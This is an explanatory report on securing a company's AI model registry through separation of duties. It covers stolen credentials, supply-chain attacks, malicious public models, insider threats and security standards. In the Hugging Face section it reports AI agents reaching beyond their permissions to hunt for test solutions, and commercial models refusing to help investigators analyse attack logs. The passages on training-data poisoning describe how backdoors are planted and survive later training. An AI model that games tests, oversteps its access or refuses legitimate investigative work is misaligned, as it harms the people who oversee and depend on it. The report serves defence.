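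The log makes the review quicker by showing which rights each identity has used. If the researcher hasn't downloaded a model for three months, the company can probably remove that right. Emergency rights are an exception, since Pellam hopes nobody will need them. After removing rights, the company should recalculate the smallest group that could put an unreviewed model into production. Someone other than the cloud administrator should approve the result, because the administrator's rights are among the most dangerous on the list.

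The reviewer's temporary right to register models, granted on Tuesday afternoon, could remain in place for up to three months, until the next review, if nobody noticed it. Pellam can avoid this by giving temporary rights an expiry date and sending an alert for every permission change.

The review should also cover who can change the logging settings, who is exempt from logging and who can read the logs. On Google Cloud, the ordinary log-viewing role doesn't show data-access records in their default location, so investigators need a separate role to read them. Pellam should give its investigators that role before an incident, so that they don't have to request it from an administrator they may be investigating.

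## How stolen credentials and poisoned models reach production

However carefully Pellam limits access, some accounts must be able to change the registry and deploy models, and an outsider may steal their credentials. What the thief can do depends on the account. The table assumes that Pellam has set up the separate rights and the deployment check described above.

| What the attacker controls | What the separation blocks | What it leaves open |
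|---|---|---|
| The right to write to the registry | Getting an unreviewed version served | Sending the reviewer a harmful version, spoiling records |
| The release pipeline's credentials | Approving a version | Copying the weights, choosing among approved versions, changing the software around the model |
| The registry server's own identity | Getting altered files served | Copying, overwriting or deleting every file the server can reach |

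### Write access to the registry

Suppose a thief takes the training job's credentials and registers version 16, a copy of loan-reader with a backdoor. In Pellam's early days, when one account had every permission, the thief could have released it within minutes. Now the reviewer has to approve version 16 before it can be released.

On MLflow's open-source server, the thief can also mark version 16 as approved, but the production servers still won't load it without the reviewer's signature. The release fails and triggers an alert, which inconveniences Pellam but doesn't affect any loans.

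The reviewer is then the obvious target, because some model formats can run code on any machine that opens them. A thief who can't approve version 16 may hope that the reviewer will open it on a computer where its code can steal the reviewer's login. Pellam should test new versions on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, and have the reviewer sign approvals on a different one. The thief can also falsify test scores or, if the stolen account can delete versions, remove the older ones that staff would need for a rollback. Training jobs don't need to delete anything, so Pellam can withhold that right without disrupting training.

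### The pipeline's credentials

A thief with the release pipeline's credentials can copy loan-reader and switch customers to any older version that Pellam still allows, but can't sign an approval for a new version.

The pipeline may have other rights that undo this protection. If it can change the software on the servers, for example, the thief can start a server without the deployment check. Pellam should require the check on every server through cluster settings that the pipeline can't edit.

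Attackers stole a credential of this kind in March 2026 and used it to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package that lets programs call many companies' language models through one interface. These versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe how the company they run lost the credential. Every step of its pipeline ran in one shared environment, which also held long-lived publishing credentials. One step ran Trivy, a security scanner that attackers had compromised, without specifying which version to use. Trivy could therefore read the publishing credentials, although it only needed to examine code.

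PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious LiteLLM versions and gives the exposure as 2 hours and 32 minutes. Dholakia and Jaff put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably better, because PyPI runs the index that distributed the packages and its report breaks the delay into stages, with the first complaint arriving after 79 minutes.

PyPI also estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were taking whatever version was newest. This is consistent with the figure of 119,000, which is 46% of the some 258,000 installations that took place during the exposure, at about 1,700 a minute. Companies that had already pinned an older version didn't receive the malicious one. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM as saying that its official container image, which pins its dependencies,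 was also unaffected.

LiteLLM is fixing this by moving unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into four isolated environments, so that a compromised scanner can't reach the publishing credentials. Pellam has the same weakness if its release pipeline runs the researcher's test script under the pipeline's own account.

LiteLLM is also replacing its permanent credentials with short-lived ones, as PyPI recommends. Short-lived credentials don't help much while an attacker's code is running inside the job that receives them. On May 11, 2026, attackers got their code into the release process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript tools. They took the temporary identity that the process used for signing, and they published 84 malicious package files. The attack then spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI company Mistral.

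According to SLSA (2026), the malicious TanStack packages carried valid provenance records that named the right repository and release process. A policy that accepted only the expected builder would have let them through, because the expected builder had produced them. SLSA blames the attack on poor isolation on the build platform and argues that a platform meeting its third level would have stopped it. That level requires a platform to keep its signing keys out of reach of the code it builds and to stop one build from interfering with the next.

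An attacker who got code into Pellam's training job could likewise obtain a genuine signature on a tampered model. The reviewer would still have to approve the model, but would be relying on an authentic record of a corrupted run. It might help if Pellam's comparison program also reported any version whose training run failed, which would take little work to add. Both runs that published TanStack's malicious packages failed, and SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published by failed runs would have revealed the attack within minutes.

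### The registry server's own identity

A registry usually runs as a server, which needs its own identity to reach its database and often the storage bucket. That identity is easy to overlook because it is not used to make release decisions, and Pellam left it off its original list of six.

Attackers targeted this kind of identity in August 2026 through a flaw in MLflow, CVE-2026-64849. MLflow's registry can send webhooks, which are automatic messages to other programs when something happens to a model. By default, anyone who could reach the server over the network could manage its webhooks. Arghire's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that attackers used this to make servers send requests inside their own cloud networks, looking for cloud credentials and other secrets.

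Cyber Daily reports that the flaw became public on August 2 and that attackers were targeting it within hours of its receiving a catalogue number on August 17. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the catalogue entry, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and shows that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it as under attack on August 19. A team that waited for the catalogue number before installing a fix would have been too late.

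Accounts differ on who was exposed. Arghire quotes the security firm WatchTowr as saying that the flaw affects every version before 3.15.0, which fixes it. According to Rapid7 (2026), the flaw first appears in version 3.3.0, and outsiders can use it only if the server's login is turned off. Even with MLflow's built-in login turned on, someone who had stolen the training job's username and password might still be able to move up from that job's limited rights to those of the server.

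Anyone who steals the registry server's credentials can do whatever the server is allowed to do. If Pellam's registry server can read and write the pellam-models bucket, the thief can copy every version of loan-reader and overwrite or delete the originals. The deployment check would reject the overwritten files, so customers would be safe from a tampered model, but Pellam might have no good copy left to serve. If the server could also start deployments, perhaps to make releases more convenient, the thief could too, and one theft would compromise both the registry and the deployment system.

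A GitHub advisory about an older MLflow flaw had already recommended limiting the server's cloud credentials to MLflow's own files. Pellam can go further and give the registry no access to the model files if it stores only pointers to them and the training job and release pipeline reach the bucket with their own credentials. If the server does need to read files, Pellam should raise an alert when the server's identity is used from an unfamiliar network address. Otherwise a thief's downloads would look like the registry's ordinary traffic.

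### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Stolen service credentials also played a large part in an intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents took cloud and cluster credentials and entered several internal clusters over a weekend. The agents came from OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that the company was testing its models' hacking abilities with safeguards deliberately reduced, and that the models went looking for the test's solutions.

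Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications it hosts, and verified that its container images and published packages were clean. In its disclosure, it did not credit separation of duties for this outcome.

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises a longer report that Hugging Face published on July 27. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach credential stores and cluster keys, but the agents still opened one secret that contained 136 keys. The agents also obtained write permissions and reached a few source-code repositories, although Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in anything it shipped.

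The agents' aim may explain this better than any access rule, since they wanted test answers and altering a model wouldn't have helped them. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that the agents ran every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. An attacker who wanted to change a model might have done more with the same permissions. The case is therefore good evidence of how far stolen service credentials can take an intruder, but weak evidence of how well separation protects models. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* draws the same conclusion about credentials and recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials and close monitoring of software accounts.

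Good logs also helped Hugging Face investigate the intrusion. The company detected it through monitoring that uses a language model to screen security alerts. It then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this analysis took hours instead of days.

Commercial models refused to process the attack commands in Hugging Face's log because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Pellam should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

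The later report raised the count to about 17,600 actions. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary, which dates the first recovered action to the early morning of July 9 and the last to the afternoon of July 13. That is an average of about 160 an hour. Most failed, according to Forlini, but an attacker who can make 160 attempts between two runs of Pellam's hourly comparison doesn't need a high success rate. Alerts on refused requests and permission changes should reach someone immediately, including at weekends. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

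Much of the reconstruction relied on the agents' own logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside machine during its response and matched with its platform's records. Few victims will recover such logs, so Pellam would have to be able to reconstruct an attack from its own logs alone.

### Malicious models on public hubs

An attacker can also reach Pellam without stealing anything, by publishing a harmful model and waiting for someone to download it. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026. The scan found five malicious models from two attackers, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The number of people affected may be lower, since one person can download a model several times.

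All five used GGUF, a file format popular for running language models on a personal computer. In the larger campaign, which Düzgün calls Mir2k, the attacker uploaded two models whose files contained a hidden program for remotely controlling Windows computers. At first nothing started the program. On the day of the scan, the attacker rewrote both models' prompt templates so that each model would output instructions for users to run a command that unpacked the program. Anyone who had inspected the templates a day earlier would have missed the attack.

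A private copy pinned by digest protects against that kind of change. Suppose Pellam had copied one of these models into its own storage the day before and recorded the digests of its files. The attacker's new template wouldn't have reached Pellam's training job, which would still be reading the private copy. If the job had fetched the public files again, their digests wouldn't have matched the recorded ones.

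However, the hidden program was in the files from the start, so Pellam's private copy would have contained it and the recorded digest would have matched. Pinning preserves a model as it was when copied, whether or not it was safe. Pellam therefore has to inspect the files before it records their digests. Düzgün offers a tool that looks for hidden data and suspicious templates without running the model, and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. The usual loader for Safetensors, another common format, offers some protection because it rejects files with extra data at the end, but a malicious template works in that format too.

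PyPI suggests waiting, for example three days, before using new software packages, so that others have time to find malware. Such a wait would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM versions, which were gone within three hours. Waiting is less useful against an attacker like Mir2k, who delays arming the files, unless someone finds the dormant program in the meantime.

Five models in more than three million is only roughly one in 650,000, but this counts only the kinds of tampering that the scan could recognise, which would not include a backdoor in the weights. Other scans use wider definitions and get much larger numbers. Nguyen and colleagues started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, many of them for formats that can run code when a program loads them. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious, and one of their examples is a text classifier with over 655,000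 downloads. Still, open-source projects referred to 3,757 of the flagged models, and developers had fine-tuned 419 further models from them. Pellam also builds loan-reader by fine-tuning a base model, so it should check that model's history as well as the files it downloads.

### Models poisoned during training

Every attack described so far leaves a sign that a control could catch, such as a missing signature or a strange download. An attacker who poisons the training data may leave no such sign. The model passes every gate with valid approvals, without the attacker having controlled any of Pellam's accounts.

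The attacker may not need much poisoned data either. Banerjee and Aarne report that Anthropic researchers planted backdoors in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents. The same number was enough for the larger models, even though they learn from far more text. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that the same research found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Banerjee and Aarne think the result suggests that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That goes beyond the sizes tested, though they also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones.

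If an attack needs the same number of poisoned documents regardless of dataset size, those documents become harder to find as datasets grow. Suppose 250 poisoned documents are scattered among 10 million, and staff read 10,000 chosen at random. They would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one. With 100 million documents, the chance would fall to about 2.5%.

Poisoning has already worked outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that was later used to train DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

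When a company adapts someone else's model, its own training may not remove a backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) describes models trained first on data that was 0.1% poisoned, then through three stages of clean training: worked examples, comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. With one poison design, models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters kept the backdoor through all three stages. Another design left a much weaker backdoor, so an attacker has to know how to write the poison.

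The same experiments show why a reviewer would probably approve such a model. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ability tests. Without the trigger, they produced the harmful output in at most 0.06% of samples, so 1,000 ordinary test questions would elicit it less than once on average. An attacker can make accidental discovery even less likely by requiring two triggers together, such as a specific phrase and a company's name.

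These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough to survive all that later training. *The 'Sure' Trap* cites earlier work in which poison survived later training at rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, or 1,000 to 10,000 documents in a collection of 10 million. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reviews attempts to remove backdoors with clean fine-tuning and finds that some backdoors persist. Its own experiments suggest that survival depends partly on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Pellam can't tell how any backdoor in its model was trained, so it shouldn't rely on fine-tuning loan-reader to remove one.

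An attacker could also poison the model through Pellam's own data. If Pellam fine-tunes loan-reader on past loan applications, anyone who applies for a loan can write part of the training data. An attacker could submit applications that all contain the same unusual phrase. The model learns from staff decisions, so staff would also have to approve many of these applications, which makes the attack slower and more expensive but not impossible.

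Separation can help with the data that Pellam controls. The company can require a second person to approve each change to the dataset and prevent the training job from editing it. It can't do this for the web pages that went into the base model years earlier. For that data, Banerjee and Aarne assume that nobody can be certain the model is clean, so they recommend monitoring what it does in use and blocking harmful actions. Pellam already has a simple form of this protection because loan-reader only writes recommendations and staff make the decisions, but it works only while staff keep reading the applications themselves.

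## What the separation does against insiders

An employee who wants to harm Pellam already has a login. How much separation helps depends on which access right the employee uses.

| What the insider does | Right used | What separation does |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a model | Read | Leaves a record, if the company logs reads |
| Registers a tampered version | Register | Forces a second person to approve it, knowingly or not |
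| Overwrites an approved version's files | Write to storage | Keeps the files from customers, if servers run the deployment check |
| Spoils a colleague's training run | Write to training storage or code | Leaves a record at most |
| Deploys a version nobody approved | Deploy | Prevents it, if servers run the deployment check |
| Switches customers to an older approved version | Deploy | Leaves a record |
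| Changes the instructions or settings around a model | Configuration | Nothing, unless those changes need approval too |

Four documented cases test parts of this table. None involved a model registry, as far as the companies and prosecutors have described them, so they are better evidence of how insiders behave than of how well registry controls work.

### Copying what the job allows

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies at the time, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the pages to his own computer. They described Google's AI chips, its networking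 hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The Department of Justice doesn't mention model weights.

Separating the registry from deployment would have made no difference, because Ding needed only read access. A limit on download volume might not have helped either. He copied about 40 pages a week on average, or about 2,000 a year. At roughly 3,000 characters a page, that is about 6 MB of plain text, less than a two-thousandth of the size of loan-reader. Drawings would add to that, but a threshold set to catch someone copying 14 GB of weights would still probably miss a year of documents. Pellam's design notes and training code therefore need their own read limits, since a competitor could use them to build a similar model without access to the registry.

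The case also shows that a download log can help prove that someone took a file, but prosecutors need other evidence to prove why. The Wire China reports that Ding's lawyers described the material as personal notes to help him remember his work, and that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the espionage counts, but not the theft counts, because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

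Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that the judge sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sentence was far below the maximum and came more than three years after the last upload, which matters to anyone counting on the threat of prison to deter insiders.

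Some theft doesn't involve files. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. According to the criminal complaint described in ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), cameras elsewhere in the office had shown an OpenAI engineer near the room about half a dozen times in September, though the engineer wasn't authorized to use it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded the engineer checking behind the television. The FBI arrested the engineer on October 9.

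According to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026), the engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations and faces trial on January 20, 2027. Prosecutors have not charged the engineer with espionage. If the allegation is true, the engineer targeted conversations between executives, which registry permissions do not protect.

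OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The strength of that assurance depends on the records OpenAI checked, which it hasn't published. If Pellam had kept its cloud provider's default settings, it could truthfully say the same after an employee had copied every version of loan-reader.

### Planting a changed model

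Suppose Pellam's researcher wants loan-reader to favour a relative's business and uses the training job to register a tampered version 17. If the researcher asks the reviewer for help, the reviewer may refuse and report the request. If the researcher says nothing, the separation stops version 17 only if the reviewer's tests find the change.

Training data is a subtler route. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish early training data, much of it from the public web, from the smaller private datasets that developers use later to shape a model's behaviour. An outsider can poison the public data but can't easily control what gets through the developer's filters. Poisoning the private data usually takes an insider, who can read the filtering code and write examples to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet the private data less thoroughly because they worry more about the public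 web.

A second person who approves changes to the dataset may spot crude poisoning, such as the same odd phrase in every example. Banerjee and Aarne describe a much better hidden attack called Phantom Transfer. In tests, a language model checking the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples, even when it was given an exact description of how the attack worked and what the poisoned model would do. A human colleague skimming a few hundred rows would probably do no better. In another attack they describe, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour has to appear in the data, because the model learns both by generalising from other examples.

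The second approval would still put two names on the dataset change, so Pellam would know where to start investigating if loan-reader later misbehaved. Pellam could also keep the people who write training data away from the filtering code, so that nobody could tune examples to get past it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this kind of division for frontier developers, but warn that it slows work, may make the filters worse, and concentrates power in the few people who know the whole system. At a company of Pellam's size, only one person might know the whole system.

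An insider may also want only to make a model fail. In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced that it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with the training of a research team's model. It said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected, and disputed online reports of very large losses. The harm happened during training, before there was a finished model to register or approve. That the products were unharmed is weak evidence that separation works, because the intern may never have tried to reach them.

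Least privilege is more useful than separation of duties against this kind of sabotage. Pellam's researchers probably share a pool of machines and storage. If each training job can write only to its own folder, one researcher can't corrupt a colleague's saved checkpoints. The folders need a common administrator, who could still corrupt them, and a researcher can always ruin their own run. Banerjee and Aarne consider this damage relatively easy to detect because a degraded model does worse on ordinary tests. Finding the cause may take longer, because a team that sees a run fail will usually suspect a bug first and may repeat the run several times before looking for a culprit.

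### Changing what users get without changing the model

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator gives a model along with each user's message. Grok then began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. xAI said the following night, in a post quoted by Gizmodo, that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

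No weights had to change, so even if Grok had been served from a registry with signed models, every digest could have matched and customers would have received the same answers. Pellam has this weakness if its manifest covers loan-reader's prompt template, which arranges the text the model reads, but the system prompt is stored in a settings file on the serving cluster. An engineer could add a line instructing the model to recommend every applicant in a certain town, and the deployment check would still pass.

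xAI did have a rule requiring review. "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident," the company said, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI promised extra checks to keep employees from changing the prompt without review. This suggests that at least one person could change the live prompt directly, and that the review was a procedure staff were supposed to follow, with no technical barrier behind it. The company's account doesn't settle this, though. Someone might instead have approved their own change, or got a colleague to approve it without reading it, and each of those would need a different fix.

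xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved in the May change. Without knowing who made the change and how, outsiders can't tell whether the new checks address the cause.

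Pellam should put the system prompt and any other setting that changes the answers in the signed manifest. These include the rules for routing requests between versions, the filters applied to the model's output, and the settings that control how randomly it chooses words. The server would then refuse to start with a prompt the reviewer hadn't approved. If the service can reload its settings while running, it has to repeat the check at each reload, because otherwise an insider could change them after the server starts.

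Review is also likely to work better for prompts than for weights, because a colleague can read a one-line change in a minute and ask what it is for. Prompts change more often than models, so Pellam could let any engineer who didn't write the change approve it, and save the reviewer's time for new weights. Pellam would still need to run its usual tests on the new prompt, since a harmless-looking sentence can have unexpected effects.

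xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. DiResta, a researcher who studies online manipulation, thought this could be a positive step or "transparency theater" that ends once it becomes embarrassing. Publication lets outsiders object to an instruction they can see. It doesn't prove that the published prompt is the one in use, so an insider who changed only the live copy would leave the public page looking normal. A program that compared the two every few minutes would catch that, provided the insider couldn't edit the program.

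### Executives who can override the controls

Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as "moderately likely" to attack the integrity of an AI system and nation-states as the most likely attackers. The rating for insiders is a judgement and isn't based on a count of incidents. The two groups overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Other insiders may act from ideology or a personal grievance. Banerjee and Aarne think legal penalties deter some insiders, but that those who do act are more likely to succeed than outsiders because they have legitimate access and know where the monitoring has gaps. They also consider US law unclear when no foreign government is involved, since to their knowledge nobody has tested the main computer-crime statute against employees who use authorized access to tamper with a model.

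Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about executives, who can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the people who review it. They cite the frauds at Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what concentrated power without accountability can do. In their worst scenario, a chief executive gives a highly capable model a hidden loyalty. They also worry about junior researchers, who handle weights and data directly and attract less attention than executives.

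A more ordinary case would defeat Pellam's controls. Suppose its chief executive wants loan-reader to recommend more loans before a funding round, and the reviewer has rejected the version that does. The chief executive can't register, approve or deploy anything, but they can tell the reviewer to sign, or replace the reviewer with someone who will. They can also tell the cloud administrator to turn off the deployment check. Separation of duties depends on the people holding the rights being able to refuse each other, and an employee may not feel able to refuse the person who sets their pay.

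If the reviewer gives in to pressure, the approval will still carry a valid signature from the right person, and the comparison program will find nothing wrong. So Pellam has to make such pressure harder to apply and harder to hide, which means giving some power to people the chief executive doesn't manage.

One measure is to send Pellam's outside auditor a copy of every approval, rejection and permission change as it is logged, under a contract that only the board can end. The chief executive could still have the check turned off, but couldn't later delete the evidence or claim that the reviewer had never objected. The copy has to include rejections and the reviewer's reasons, because otherwise the auditor would see one ordinary approval and have no reason to ask about it.

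The board could protect the reviewer more directly by requiring its own consent before anyone dismisses the reviewer, cuts their pay or moves them to another job, and by letting the reviewer report to a director without going through management. It could also receive a notice each time someone uses the emergency override or changes the list of trusted keys. Directors can ask why a company replaced its reviewer two days after a rejection even if they don't understand the model.

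A third party's signature is stricter than either, because it can stop a release before it happens. The deployment check could require two signatures on any new version of loan-reader, one from Pellam's reviewer and one from an outside firm that has run its own tests. The chief executive would then have to persuade someone who works elsewhere. This only works if the chief executive can't get the check changed, so the outside firm or the board would also have to approve changes to the cluster's settings. Requiring the outside signature would slow every release, and Pellam would have to let outsiders test its model. If the tests need the weights, one more organisation would have a chance to copy them. Pellam might require the outside signature only for changes that affect who gets a loan.

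All of these depend on who chooses the outsiders. If the chief executive can hire and dismiss the auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. If the chief executive also owns most of the voting shares, they can probably replace the board. Pellam's staff and customers would then depend on a regulator or a court, or on an employee willing to speak publicly.

Some executive decisions to change a model are legitimate, but nobody outside the company can see them. DiResta proposes that companies disclose when they have manually adjusted a model's behaviour in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision, and keep audit trails for what the model produces. Disclosure wouldn't stop Pellam's chief executive from changing the model, but the executive would have to defend the change to investors and customers or lie about it.

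### Whether a second approver reduces harm

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring several people to authorise each deployment and independently verifying that the model in use matches an authorised checkpoint. They also recommend logging who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it should behave. They cite no measurement of how much harm these measures prevent, and the closest large body of data concerns money.

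*Occupational Fraud 2024*, the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' two-yearly survey of its members, covers 1,921 cases they investigated. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 32% of cases, and someone overriding existing controls in 19%. The median loss was $500,000 when an owner or executive committed the fraud and $60,000 when an ordinary employee did. This gap fits the concern about executives, but they also control larger sums, so override may explain only part of it.

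The survey also compares losses at organisations with and without particular controls. Four controls, including surprise audits and hotlines for reporting suspicions, were associated with losses at least 50% lower. The comparison doesn't include dual approval, so the survey gives no direct estimate of that control's effect.

Even if it did, the comparison could mislead, because every organisation in the survey suffered a fraud. If a control prevents a fraud completely, that case never enters the data. Suppose two groups of 100 companies are alike except that one uses dual approval, which stops most small frauds and no large ones.

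| | Without dual approval | With dual approval |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds of $50,000 | 6 | 1 |
| Frauds of $500,000 | 4 | 4 |
| Total losses | $2.3 million | $2.05 million |
| Median loss per fraud | $50,000 | $500,000 |

Dual approval halved the number of frauds and reduced total losses. But in a survey of the victims, the median loss would be ten times as high at companies that used dual approval as at those that didn't.

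Other errors would make the control look better than it is. Companies that require two approvals may also pay for hotlines, audits and background checks, and any of these could be the real reason for their smaller losses. But the control will look worse than it is if a company adopts dual approval after a large fraud and the investigator records it as a company with the control. The 19% figure is also limited, because it counts the times when someone got past a control and there is no count of the people who gave up because of one.

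An experiment would avoid most of these problems but would need to be enormous. Suppose 1% of teams suffer insider harm each year and dual approval halves that rate. If an experiment randomly assigned 1,000 teams to use dual approval and another 1,000 to go without it, we would expect about five incidents in the first group and ten in the second after a year. Even if dual approval had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in ten.

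Pellam can at least measure how often its own reviewer notices a tampered version. Someone outside the review team could slip 20 tampered versions into the queue over a year, or about one in every 78 reviews at 30 a week, and block them from production whatever the reviewer decides. If the reviewer caught 15, the true rate would probably lie between about 51% and 91%. Even that imprecise estimate would show whether the second approval is more than a formality. The result would depend on how well the staged versions imitate real tampering, and it couldn't show how the reviewer would respond to a bribe or an order from the chief executive.

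## What general security and financial rules require

Several security and financial rules require companies to separate duties, although nobody has measured how much harm a second approver prevents. The clauses discussed here can apply to a model registry even though they don't mention one, because a registry is an information system and a new version of loan-reader is a change to a production service.

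A rule *requires* separation if it orders companies to divide conflicting duties. It *implies* separation if it sets a goal that companies usually meet by dividing duties, such as limiting who can change a system. It *recommends* separation if it suggests dividing duties but lets companies decline. Most of the rules in this section would bind Pellam only after it signed a contract, sought a certificate or sold shares to the public.

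### NIST's catalogue of controls

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of security measures for US federal agencies, which other organisations may use voluntarily. Agencies rate each system as low, moderate or high impact according to the harm a failure could cause. A companion NIST document gives a baseline, or starting list of controls, for each rating.

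AC-5 explicitly requires separation of duties. An organisation must document which duties need separating and set its permissions to match. However, it chooses the duties itself, so an agency could separate ordering from payment and overlook its models. That omission is harder to defend given NIST's notes on the control, in which NIST warns that violations can span several systems and advises organisations to consider all their systems together. At Pellam, someone who checked the registry and the serving cluster one at a time might not notice that the same engineer controlled both. NIST also advises against letting the people who administer access run the audit functions. Pellam's separate log account follows that advice.

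AC-6 (least privilege) implies separation of duties but doesn't require it, because a company can comply and still give one person a job that needs every right. CM-5 restricts who can change a system, but a company can comply by limiting changes to one engineer with full access. AU-6 and AU-9 cover reviewing logs and protecting them from tampering, which implies that the people named in a log shouldn't control it.

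The table shows which baselines include these controls. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, an extra measure that an organisation can add to the basic control.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-5: separate duties | No | Yes | Yes |
| AC-6: least privilege | No | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5: restrict who can make changes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CM-5(4): two people authorise a change | No | No | No |
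| CM-5(5): limit rights to change production | No | No | No |
| AU-6: review logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-6(3): compare logs from different systems | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9: protect logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9(4): let only some administrators manage logs | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9(2): store logs on a separate system | No | No | Yes |

AU-6(3) describes work like Pellam's hourly comparison of its registry and deployment logs, so a federal agency with a moderate-impact registry should already be doing something similar. But no baseline includes dual authorization, which blocks a change until two people approve it, or AC-6(8), which stops specified software from running with more rights than its user has. AC-6(8) addresses the weakness that would let Pellam's researcher deploy a model through a test script.

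The baselines may leave these out partly because they don't assume an organisation faces insider threats. NIST says organisations that do face them should expect to need further controls. Any company with employees has potential insiders, so Pellam should treat the moderate baseline as a minimum and add dual authorization for changes to loan-reader.

Organisations can also adjust the baselines. The U.S. Department of Education added AC-5 and AC-6 to its low baseline in December 2022. Tarleton State University's *AC-5* is narrower than NIST's baseline, requiring separation of duties for high-impact systems even though it notes that NIST includes the control in its moderate baseline. A small organisation may replace separation with more frequent audits, role-specific training or stronger staff screening, but it has to explain why and accept the remaining risk. The baseline also matters for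 AI because NIST's draft guidance on AI systems assumes that the moderate one is already in place.

### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Companies usually adopt it to earn a certificate that customers recognise. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls, down from 114 in the previous one, according to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*.

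Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* quotes control 5.3: "Conflicting duties and conflicting areas of responsibility shall be segregated." This requires separation, but a company may be able to avoid it. According to The Art of Service's *ISO 27001:2022 5.3*, each company records in a Statement of Applicability whether it includes or excludes each control and why. ISMS.online adds that small organisations unable to divide duties can use monitoring, audit trails and management supervision instead.

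A company also has to decide which of its duties conflict. Pellam should list registering, approving and deploying a model as duties that conflict with one another. If its list covers only payments and payroll, an auditor who works from it may never look at the registry.

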